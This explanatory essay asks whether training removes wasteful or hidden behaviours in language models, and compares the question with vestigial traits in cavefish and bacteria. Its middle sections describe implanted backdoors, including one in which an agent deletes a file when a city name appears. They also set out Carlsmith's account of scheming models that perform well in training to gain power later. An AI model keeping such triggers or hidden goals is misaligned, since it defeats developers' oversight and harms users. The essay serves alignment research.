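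*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,023 responses from a small model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. The responses contained an average of 106 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking. Incorrect responses contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. Hard problems could explain this difference, since they tend to cause both hesitation and mistakes.

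When Ding and colleagues made eight of these words and phrases less likely, the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response on a standard set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same at every difficulty level. Most of the hesitation was therefore unnecessary, at least for this model and these problems.

One reason for the excess is that a single unnecessary check can lead to several more. Ding and colleagues took 100 responses without the word "wait" and inserted it once in each. Over the next 20 positions, the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word again.

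Newer models still write a lot of unnecessary text. Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps in models from 2026.

### A formula that favours long failures

Some training formulas encourage longer outputs. The original version of GRPO does this by dividing each attempt's effect by the number of tokens in that attempt. Ding and colleagues use a version that divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

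Suppose a group contains two correct attempts and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1 and −1. In each pair, one attempt has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. The table gives the push on each token, in millionths:

| Attempt | Original GRPO | Division by the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +250 | +100 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +63 | +100 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −250 | −100 |
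| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −63 | −100 |

The original formula favours longer attempts among wrong answers and shorter attempts among correct ones, so it encourages brevity on problems that a model usually gets right.

Dividing by the group's total removes this bias, but it does not penalise waste. Training still reinforces every token in a correct attempt by the same amount, whether the attempt is short or long. Developers also have to change the reward if they want to favour short attempts.

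### How a length penalty works

The simplest length penalty charges a fixed price for each token:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − price × number of tokens

With a price of 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.90 if the model uses 1,000 tokens and 0.70 if it uses 3,000.

Developers can also set a token limit. Zhu and Li describe two measures of concise accuracy that could serve as rewards. The strict one gives no credit for a correct answer that exceeds the limit, while the gentler one reduces the credit as the excess grows. Neither measure penalises waste below the limit, so with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a model could use 3,900 on a simple addition and still get full credit.

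A limit can also arise by accident. Biddulph noticed that the model in OpenAI's cheating experiment often left out words such as "the" and "is". He guessed that some attempts had failed because they ran out of time or space. The model might have learned from these failures to drop short words everywhere, but not to avoid particular lines of useless reasoning, because those rarely grew long enough to cause a failure.

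A price per token puts much more pressure on long habits than on short ones. The two-option model of reinforcement learning shows how large the difference is. With a step size of 0.1, training needed about 10,800 updates to bring a habit down from 99 to 50 per cent when the habit lowered the expected reward by 0.1. The number of updates rises in proportion as the cost falls. At a price of 0.0001 per token, it would be:

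| Useless text | Cost in reward | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens of repeated checking | 0.3 | about 3,600 |
| 300 tokens of vestigial reasoning | 0.03 | about 36,000 |
| A five-token sentence such as "Numbers reward patience" | 0.0005 | about 2.2 million |

The exact figures depend on the simplified model, but they show why a length penalty could halve the length of an AI system's reasoning and still leave its short verbal habits unchanged. Real attempts also vary in length by hundreds or thousands of tokens for other reasons, so a five-token reduction is hard to detect.

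A penalty also works only if there are shorter attempts to reward, but Ding and colleagues point out that a model with a strong habit of overthinking rarely writes one. Their method, DuP-PO, supplies them by having the model write some attempts normally during training and others with the hesitation words blocked. The update also weights these words differently from the rest of the text, so they do not simply share the credit or blame for the whole attempt.

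DuP-PO cut the model's token use by 6 to 20 per cent and improved its accuracy on mathematics problems. The method does not penalise length, and it relies on researchers to list the suspect words in advance. The result suggests that training can remove a known habit quite easily when developers provide both the alternative and the credit assignment. It is weaker evidence that training would find and remove habits nobody had listed.

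Results with direct penalties on length are less encouraging, according to Ding and colleagues, who say it is hard to save tokens this way without losing accuracy. In a small trial, Marjanović and colleagues trained a model with several rewards for keeping to a token budget and also found a trade-off between meeting the budget and answering correctly.

### When the penalty removes something useful

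This trade-off arises because a length penalty applies to all text, including text that helps. Suppose a model ends each solution with a check that takes 1,000 tokens and raises its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.0001, the check lowers the average reward by 0.10 and raises it by only 0.05. Training would therefore remove the check, and the model would become less accurate.

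This is an improvement by the standard of the objective. Whether the developer would agree depends on whether 5 more correct answers in 100 are worth 100,000 tokens. They may not be in a homework helper, but they almost certainly are in a program that calculates drug doses. The check breaks even at a penalty of 0.00005 per token, and at any lower penalty, keeping it earns more reward.

GRPO complicates this calculation because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group where two attempts include the check and two do not, there is about a 73 per cent chance that all four are correct, in which case their rewards differ only by the penalty for the check. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this difference until the attempts without the check have advantages of +1 and those with it have −1, however small the penalty is. The check prevents errors too rarely to make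 up for this. Even a tiny penalty could therefore remove a useful check, unless the developers leave out the division.

A uniform penalty per token can also train a model to guess instead of reasoning through hard problems. Suppose a correct answer is rewarded with 1, and a hard problem takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning to reach a 25 per cent chance of success, while an immediate guess is right 2 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the average reward is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 for reasoning and about 0.02 for guessing, so training favours guessing.

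Developers can avoid this by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. Reasoning then has an average reward of 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.18, which is much better than guessing. But the penalty no longer discourages long failed attempts.

A model would lose less if it could tell when extra work was worthwhile. Suppose the check raises accuracy by 20 points on a difficult quarter of the problems and does nothing on the rest. Its average benefit is still 5 points, but on the difficult quarter it adds 0.20 to the average reward, against a penalty of 0.10. A model that recognised those problems could keep the check there and drop it elsewhere. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 could not adjust the length of its reasoning in this way, though R1 had not been penalised for length in training.

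Measures of efficiency involve the same kind of choice. Zhu and Li describe one that divides the square of a model's accuracy by the average number of tokens it uses. Squaring is meant to stop a model from scoring well just by being brief, but it only partly succeeds. A model with 80 per cent accuracy that averages 4,000 tokens scores 0.00016, and one with 76 per cent accuracy that averages 2,000 scores 0.00029, which seems reasonable. But a model with only 40 per cent accuracy scores higher than both, at 0.00032, if it averages 500 tokens.

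### Whether to remove the leftovers

In the comments on Biddulph's post about vestigial reasoning, one reader expected training to eliminate most tokens that do not help, and pointed out that models such as R1 reason excessively because their training had no length penalty. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, so their disagreement was more about which training objective to assume than about what training does.

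Even in the loan experiment, where the rule is simple, a penalty might take a long time to remove the reasoning. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, skipping 300 tokens of reasoning would add 0.03 to the reward. But when Arditi made the trained model answer immediately, its accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points, which would lower the average reward by at least 0.18. Keeping the reasoning would therefore earn more reward at first. A model might still shorten it gradually until it was gone, if each cut reduced the penalty by more than it reduced the reward for accuracy and the model learned to manage with less reasoning.

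Biddulph was not sure that developers should want this. He compared leftover reasoning to fossils, which biologists can use to learn about the past even though they do not show what living animals look like. The loan model's reasoning may similarly preserve what it considered before it learned the rule, while an empty chain of thought reveals nothing. He and others also worry that pressure to be brief could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

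The comparison with fossils is a modest argument for keeping useless text, because developers can study a model's past more directly by examining its earlier saved versions. Leftover reasoning is most valuable to outsiders, who usually see only the finished model.

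## Behaviours that rarely occur in training, including hidden goals

A penalty on waste affects only behaviour that occurs during training. If a model does something useless or harmful only in situations that training never presents, the behaviour does not affect its score. Similarly, a driver who signals wrongly at roundabouts may keep the habit for decades if her town has none.

### The chance that training meets a rare behaviour

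Suppose a behaviour occurs only in response to a particular kind of input, its trigger, and that a fraction q of possible training examples contain the trigger. The chance that at least one of N examples contains it is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of examples, the chance that it appears at least once in N training examples is almost equal to q × N when q × N is small. A trigger that occurs once in a billion examples has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten million. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a billion examples and reaches 95 per cent with about three billion.

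Training rarely corrects a behaviour after a single appearance of its trigger. In the two-option model of reinforcement learning, the near-certain habit took about 10,800 updates to halve. If only one update in 1,000 involved its trigger, that would take about 10.8 million updates. Imitation can work much faster, but some of the examples still have to contain the trigger or something like it.

A rare behaviour also makes little difference to the objective. If it adds 5 to the loss on one example in a million, it adds 0.000005 to the average loss. Reducing the loss by 0.00001 on every example would lower the average twice as much as removing the behaviour would.

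These calculations treat each trigger separately, but a network uses many of the same weights for different inputs. Training a model on thousands of questions about other villages also changes how it would answer a question about a village it has never been asked about. Rarity therefore protects a behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depends on weights that training on common inputs barely changes.

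### Implanted behaviours

Researchers implant rare behaviours in models to find out how long they last. They train a model to respond to a trigger in an unusual way (a backdoor), then train it on something else and check whether the trigger still works.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the models learned to behave differently depending on the year in the prompt, and kept doing so after safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), adds that such behaviour could survive imitation, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond better to them. Adversarial training may even have taught the models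 to recognise the trigger more reliably instead of removing the behaviour.

If the trigger is missing from the later training, a model with the implanted behaviour can score as well on every training input as a model without it. The elimination argument therefore gives no reason to expect a different result.

A more recent experiment shows that whether an implanted behaviour survives further training can depend on whether its trigger appears in the training text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight implanted behaviours in six language models. For example, one sequence of three unusual words made a model switch to French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". Training the models for 20 more steps on ordinary web text, about 20,000 passages, left the behaviours as strong as before. In other runs, 1 per cent of the passages, or about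 200, contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, and this was enough to remove the behaviour linked to that trigger.

Twenty steps is very little training, and longer clean training does have an effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an implanted habit of switching languages slowly weakened when pre-training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How much it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the implanting examples into the earlier data, even though every version of the habit had worked almost perfectly at first.

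Some implanted behaviours are much more fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a 2026 finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most of the behaviours that researchers implant in test models. Simple behaviours that are compatible with following instructions lasted best. When a model acquires a behaviour may also matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a behaviour faded much less under later harmless training if the model had learned it partly through midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. That comparison is based on a single run, so it may not hold generally.

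### Why training on one trigger can affect another

Training sometimes removes an implanted behaviour without ever presenting its trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Bouger and colleagues studied, training the model to ignore the trigger for German, for writing in capitals or for writing in lower case also suppressed the switch to French. Training it to ignore the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the switch to French.

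Bouger and colleagues suspected that the effect spreads when two removals change the network in similar ways. To test this, they measured how much each component's activity changed on average during each removal, then compared the two sets of changes:

distance = sum over components of |average change in removal A − average change in removal B|

If removal A changes three components by 3, 1 and 0, and removal B changes them by 2, 1 and 1, the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. When this distance was small, removing one behaviour could also affect the other. However, the measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals that change each component equally but in opposite directions have a distance of zero.

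Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a model with 8 billion weights that can use software tools. They first trained it to do something harmful, such as deleting a file, in response to a trigger such as the name of a city. They then trained it to respond differently to a second trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased the first behaviour about 56 per cent of the time. When it didn't, the first trigger most often set off the second behaviour instead. The first behaviour survived intact less often, and never when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities.

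Finally, Huang and colleagues trained the model to ignore the second trigger. This removed almost all of the first behaviours that remained, although none of the new examples contained the first trigger.

Several behaviours implanted together were harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues implanted two to four at once, training on a new trigger erased each one only about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the behaviours reinforce one another.

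These results weaken the idea that a behaviour will survive training as long as its trigger never appears. They also show that ordinary text is a poor substitute for examples that resemble the trigger. Huang and colleagues chose their extra training to disturb hidden triggers, whereas most training has other aims and would disturb them only by chance.

### Suppressed but not erased

A behaviour can disappear from a model's output while some of the internal processing behind it remains. Huang and colleagues found that some layers of a model still favoured words connected with its original trigger after the model had stopped responding to that trigger. In other runs, they trained models to mention a trigger and then carry on with the user's task. These models still recognised the trigger every time but no longer did anything harmful.

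Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied the same effect in useful skills. They trained small networks to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so a network could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one.

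After this training, some networks seemed to have lost the ability to count "a". But when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the old skill came back and the new one got worse. They call the added part a wrapper, because it changes how the network uses an existing skill but leaves the skill mostly intact.

Gradient descent can easily suppress an old skill without removing it. The quickest way to correct an output is often a small change near the end of the computation. Once that change stops the old skill from making the answer worse, the skill no longer affects the loss, so the data provide no gradient to remove it.

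Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned some of them to stop writing plot twists, and compared them with a model whose pre-training had contained no twists. After one version of the fine-tuning, 12 per cent of the stories still had a twist, the same share as in the comparison model. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists:

| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist: model that had unlearned them | Stories with a twist: model that had never learned them |
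|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 30 | 56 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 300 | 69 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 3,000 | 75 per cent | 81 per cent |

A reader who saw only the stories from before this last round of training would have judged the two models equally free of twists. The first model's faster start in that round indicates that it had kept much of what it needed to write twists. The second model caught up with enough training.

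The learning rate affects how deeply fine-tuning changes a network. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their networks at a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate, as developers often do. The higher rate sometimes altered the underlying skill, while the lower one mostly left it in place. Their networks were far smaller than today's language models, but Huang and colleagues' study suggests that larger models can also keep traces of a behaviour they no longer show.

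Saying that training removes a behaviour can mean that the model stops showing it, or that the model also loses the mechanism that produces it. Suppressing the behaviour may be enough for a developer who cares only about the output, provided nobody trains the model further. These experiments are evidence against the claim that training removes the mechanism.

### Skills that fade without practice

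Networks can also lose skills that nobody wanted to remove. A network trained on a new task often gets worse at old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have studied it since at least 1989.

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. Suppose an old skill works best when a weight w is 1, and its loss is (w − 1)². The network starts with w = 1 and an unused weight v = 0. A new task has loss (w + v − 3)², which is zero when the two weights add up to 3. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, until w = 2 and v = 1. The new task's loss is then zero, but the old skill's loss has risen from 0 to 1.

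This damage was unnecessary, since w = 1 and v = 2 would have worked for both tasks. Gradient descent changed w because this helped with the new task, and the harm to the old skill did not raise the loss because none of the new examples used that skill. If even 1 per cent of them had, the lowest possible loss would have been at w = 1 and v = 2, and training would eventually have reached it. A small share of training examples can therefore preserve a rarely used skill if the network has spare capacity.

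Forgetting is a poor way to get rid of useless behaviours because it damages useful ones just as much. In the example, the old skill would have been damaged to the same degree whether it was a party trick or the ability to recognise a medical emergency.

Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than imitation does, report that the best predictor of how much a model forgets is the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For language models, the figure was 71 per cent. Other measures, such as the size of the changes to the weights, did not predict forgetting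 consistently.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models. The rule about divergence is less certain. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation was based on only six results, so they cast some doubt on the rule but don't refute it.

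Whether an unpractised behaviour lasts seems to depend mainly on how much its weights change during later training. A behaviour is likely to survive a short period of training at a low learning rate, especially if the new tasks use different parts of the network. Long training on tasks that share its weights is more likely to remove it. Reinforcement learning probably preserves more rare behaviours than imitation does, because it keeps a model closer to its starting point.

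### Goals that do not show during training

A hidden goal would be harder to detect than an ordinary rare behaviour. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith estimated about a 25 per cent chance that standard training methods would produce scheming in an advanced model that pursues goals and understands its situation. His main reason is that many different long-term goals would lead to the same good performance in training, so developers could not use that performance to distinguish between them.

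Training can act against such a goal early on, when the model does not yet understand that it is in training and may lose reward by pursuing the goal openly. Once the model has learned to perform well for the sake of the goal, its outputs may earn as much reward as those of a model without the goal.

Unlike a dormant trigger, a goal of this kind would require the model to do some reasoning about it during training, even if the model never acted on it. The post *Deception?* discusses this wasted computation, and the question is whether training would remove it.

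### The argument that gradient descent leaves no slack

One argument that training would remove these behaviours is based on how gradient descent updates weights. It adjusts all of them at once, so no group that influences the output is exempt, and the combined change is the one that lowers the loss fastest for a step of that size. The basic procedure uses only the current loss, so past or future usefulness does not protect a part of the network that raises the loss now.

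Suppose a group of weights, H, serves a hidden goal and makes another part of the network, X, give worse predictions. Each training update would weaken the signals that H depends on and change the weights inside H to reduce the harm. It would also weaken the connections from H to X, make X less sensitive to H, and make the final output depend less on X. H should therefore not last long.

This is a good argument against anything that clearly makes the predictions worse. It is much weaker against a hidden goal that leaves them unchanged, because the slopes that would remove it are zero. Training could remove such a goal only if its reasoning took up capacity the network could otherwise use for the task.

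A structure that does some harm could survive a whole training run if the loss is almost flat around it. Suppose the structure has strength s and adds ½ks² to the loss. The slope is ks, so gradient descent shrinks the structure just as weight decay shrinks an unused weight, with k in place of the decay strength λ. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the structure's half-life is about 2,300 steps if k is 1 but about 230 million if k is 0.00001, which is much longer than a normal training run. Weight decay might remove the structure sooner, but not if the structure's weights also did something useful.

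Practical training also differs from the ideal procedure. Each update averages the gradients over a batch of examples, so a structure that hurts performance on some examples can persist if it helps enough on others. The argument applies better to pre-training, where the text is fixed, than to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts determine what it learns from.

### What a hidden goal would cost

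Carlsmith discusses what he calls a speed argument, which concerns how much extra reasoning a hidden goal would require. A model with such a goal would first have to work out that performing well now serves the goal. It would also have to check, perhaps repeatedly, whether the time had come to act on it. If it tried to advance the goal before then, it would need further reasoning and would probably lose some reward. Carlsmith thinks the first step may be easy for a capable model, but the checking could be considerably harder.

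He makes a rough estimate for the first step alone. Imagine a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If the reasoning takes ten steps, and useful work can't begin until it is finished, the cost is:

10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 per cent of the available sequence

The share would be larger in a network with fewer layers. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 was said to have about 120 layers. With ten steps per layer, as in his example, such a network could perform 1,200 steps, and the reasoning would use about 0.8 per cent of them.

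Carlsmith compares this disadvantage with a possible advantage. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training might produce one that takes fewer weights to represent than the goal the developers intended. To estimate how many weights this would save, he supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 complex concepts, such as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, which is 0.0001 per cent of the total. He thinks the real saving would be even smaller, because the model would need to represent the intended goal anyway to perform well.

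On these figures, the percentage of computation used by the extra reasoning is 1,000 times the percentage of weights saved by a simpler goal. The comparison is very loose, since a small saving in one could in principle matter more than a larger saving in the other. Carlsmith still judges that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

### Why the cost may not decide the matter

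Carlsmith doubts that this settles the question, because both effects could be "in the noise". A difference of 0.1 per cent in computation may matter less than how much room the model has for written reasoning or when developers stop training.

A small but steady push can eventually outweigh larger random ones, because random pushes partly cancel out. But if a typical random push is 1,000 times as large as the steady one, the steady one catches up only after about a million updates. The speed argument therefore holds only if the extra reasoning lowers the score and training is long and precise enough for such a small loss to matter.

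The extra reasoning could also be less of a disadvantage than Carlsmith estimated. A network can do many calculations in parallel, so the reasoning might not delay the useful work. A model with some form of memory might not have to repeat the reasoning for every input. Even if the reasoning appeared in the chain of thought, it would not lower the reward unless the developers penalised length.

Some of the reasoning may also be useful for the task. A model that carries out long projects has to make plans, predict how people will judge its work and notice when circumstances change. Training would reward these abilities whatever the model's goals were. The only waste would then be the extra work of applying them to a hidden goal, which might be very little.

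On the other side, Carlsmith considers whether a model that pursues the task for its own sake might perform better. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he expects a large payment at the end. Carlsmith would bet that the first is the better bricklayer, but he calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

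Reducing the reasoning a model needs to do could also make its hidden goal more likely to disappear. Suppose the model stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, so it no longer has to work this out. Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The model would continue to behave well without the hidden goal, which would have disappeared because the model had stopped using it.

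The content of the goal could change too. If a model would perform equally well in training to pursue either of two goals, the score doesn't favour one over the other. The goal could drift, or weight decay could alter it, much as a neutral habit can change during reinforcement learning. But it might only change from one hidden goal to another.

Experiments with implanted triggers cannot settle this dispute. Recognising a year or a city takes very little computation, so the survival of such a behaviour during training doesn't show that more computationally demanding reasoning would survive too. There is some evidence that training doesn't always remove strategic reasoning. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning sharply increased it. However, the researchers had described the situation to the model, which may have been acting out the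 scenario.

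## How biological evolution loses or keeps useless traits

Animals can also carry traits they never use. Fish that have settled in dark caves inherit genes for eyes, much as a model can carry weights for a behaviour that no input triggers. For over a century, biologists have studied what happens to such traits, so evolution is a well-documented comparison for the elimination argument.

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when individuals with that trait leave more surviving offspring than others do. The selection coefficient, s, measures a gene's advantage or disadvantage. If carriers of a gene leave 99 offspring for every 100 that others leave, the gene has a disadvantage of s = 0.01.

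### Two ways to lose a trait

Relaxed selection occurs when a trait stops helping its owners, for example because their predators have died out. The trait can then disappear in two ways. If it uses energy, individuals with less of the trait leave more offspring, and selection removes it. If it uses no extra energy, mutations can still break the genes behind it. A broken gene does its carrier no harm, so broken copies can spread by chance until the whole population has them.

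Selection usually removes useless traits faster. *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits* (2009) summarises a review by David Lahti, Norman Johnson and colleagues of more than 80 studies, which found that traits that hinder survival or reproduction tend to disappear soonest. The threespine stickleback, a small fish, needs a lot of energy and minerals to build its bony armour. In lakes without predators, sticklebacks that use less of them on armour do better, and the population loses its armour over generations. Traits also tend to disappear faster when a few simple genetic changes are enough to remove them.

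Mating traits follow the same pattern, in which a useless behaviour can persist for a long time if it does no harm. Some arthropods, the group that includes insects, have switched to reproducing without sex. According to *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, females of these species seem to have lost more of their sexual traits than males have. This is probably because the traits still put females at a disadvantage, whereas males are so rare that their traits hardly matter.

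### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra is the best-studied case because two forms of it still exist and can interbreed. One lives in rivers and can see, while the other lives in caves, where its eyes have degenerated and it has lost much or all of its colour.

Mexican cavefish save energy by having no eyes. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision takes 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish that can see, and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. River fish also use more energy by day than by night, even in constant darkness. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that cavefish have lost this rhythm, which reduces their energy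 use by 27 per cent.

These savings would matter most if food were scarce, which is uncertain. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, point out that few studies have measured the food in these caves. Charles Breder, an early observer of the fish, doubted that it was scarce. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, but the eye cells then die, so any saving probably comes from not having to maintain eyes later.

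Another blind cavefish, a species of *Eigenmannia*, senses its surroundings with an electric field. Generating such a field can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that these fish have enough food, and that they probably lost their eyes through neutral mutations. But a fish that spends energy on a sense it needs could well still save energy by losing useless eyes.

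Harmless mutations could have destroyed the tetra's eyes without any help from selection. Suppose that each copy of a gene has a probability υ of breaking in each generation. In a small population, the chance that the working gene has disappeared after t generations is about:

1 − e^(−υt)

Culver and colleagues use a υ of about 1 in 100,000, which gives any one unused gene a one-half chance of being lost after about 69,000 generations. The most thorough estimate they cite puts the split between river and cave fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, so the chance would now be 80 to 85 per cent. The formula has the same form as the one for an unused weight shrinking under weight decay, because in both cases something other than the objective wears the unused part away at a constant rate. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* uses the number of broken vision genes in another family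 of cavefish to estimate when those fish stopped depending on sight.

There has been enough time for neutral loss, but river fish that stray into the caves bring working eye genes back. In one model that Culver and colleagues describe, neutral mutation can be the main cause of eye loss only if the immigration rate is lower than the mutation rate. In a cave with 200 fish, that would mean fewer than one immigrant every 500 generations. Cave and river fish have interbred repeatedly, which counts in favour of selection. According to another calculation, blindness would need an advantage of about 1 per cent to spread. That seems plausible if eyes use 5 to 15 per cent of a fish's resting energy.

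Selection may also have removed the eyes as a side effect of improving something else. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cavefish embryos, and experiments that change its activity affect both the eyes and the number of taste buds. A mutation that helped a fish taste its food could therefore also have caused it to lose its eyes. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* argues that selection for swimming towards vibrations, which helps cavefish find prey in the dark, contributed to eye loss in a similar way.

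Not all the evidence supports this. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, crossed the cave and surface forms and found that young hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark than those with larger eyes. They tested fish in the first month of life, so smaller eyes might still benefit adults.

Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation both contributed to the loss. They complain that most studies test only whether one of the two could explain it, not how much each contributed.

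### Unused abilities in bacteria

Biologists can watch bacteria lose abilities, which they can't do with cavefish going blind. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has grown 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose. Their ancestor could also live on many other substances, but the populations no longer needed most of those abilities.

An early study by Cooper and Lenski measured how actively the bacteria respired on other foods after 20,000 generations. Separate populations had lost many of the same abilities, which suggested selection, since random mutations would have broken different genes in each. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) explains why chance seemed an unlikely cause. The ancestor's mutation rate was about one per 1,000 generations for the whole genome. At that rate, a population would pick up at most about 20 neutral mutations in 20,000 generations,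 spread over more than 4,000 genes.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the respiration test was misleading. It showed a decline even on glucose, although the bacteria had become much better at growing on it. When they measured growth directly, the result changed. The table counts combinations of a strain and a food:

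| Strains | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| All, after 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All, after 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate, after 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| High mutation rate, after 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

The strains in the last row came from populations with defects in DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If selection against unused abilities had caused most of the losses, the other strains should have lost those abilities too. Leiby and Marx therefore attribute the losses mainly to accumulated mutations.

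A further experiment suggests that much of the unused machinery was damaged but not gone. Many mutations make proteins less stable, which cooler conditions can partly offset. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the strains with a high mutation rate grew again in 35 of the 61 cases where they had stopped growing altogether. The other strains did so in only 6 of 23 such cases.

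Selection probably caused some losses. All the populations lost the ability to live on ribose early in the experiment, and growth on maltose also tended to decline. Cooper accepts that mutations explain the later decline of the strains with a high mutation rate, but still attributes some of the earlier losses to selection.

The strains with a normal mutation rate kept most of their other abilities for 50,000 generations. Some of these abilities may have been useful, because the bacteria excrete acetate and dead cells leak their contents, so small amounts of other food were available. By generation 20,000, improvement on acetate was more widespread than improvement on any other food except glucose.

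### Costs too small for selection to remove

Even a costly trait can persist, because luck also affects who leaves offspring. A gene that is slightly harmful can become universal by chance, and this happens more easily in a small population. Biologists measure the strength of chance by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with as much random change as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of individuals. Selection reliably removes a trait only if the trait's disadvantage is greater than about:

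1 ÷ Nₑ

In species that carry two copies of each gene, the threshold is about half as high, which makes little difference to a rough comparison.

Suppose that an individual acquires 1,000 extra base pairs, or letters, of useless DNA. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates the disadvantage per base pair at about 10⁻⁸ in *E. coli* and 10⁻¹¹ in the much larger cells of animals, where a little extra DNA is a smaller share of the energy needed to build a cell. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* gives the population sizes:

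| | *E. coli* | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size | 400 million | 100,000 |
| Threshold, 1 ÷ Nₑ | 0.0000000025 | 0.00001 |
| Disadvantage of 1,000 useless base pairs | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| Disadvantage ÷ threshold | 4,000 | 0.001 |

Selection would remove the extra DNA from the bacteria, but in mice the burden of carrying it is a thousand times too small for selection to act on. According to the same source, in an animal population with an effective size (Nₑ) of one million, an insertion must be longer than 10,000 base pairs before selection can remove it because of this burden. However, the source's own rounded figures give a threshold of 100,000 base pairs.

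Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, report the same tendency for whole genes, whose energy burden generally gets smaller as cells get larger. A gene that a cell uses takes more energy than idle DNA, because the cell also has to make RNA and protein from it. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* cites an estimate for yeast in which duplicating any gene, and so doubling its output, would take enough extra energy for selection to act against it. Yeast can therefore keep some idle DNA more easily than it can keep making useless protein. Likewise, a language model can keep unused circuits more easily than it can keep producing useless text.

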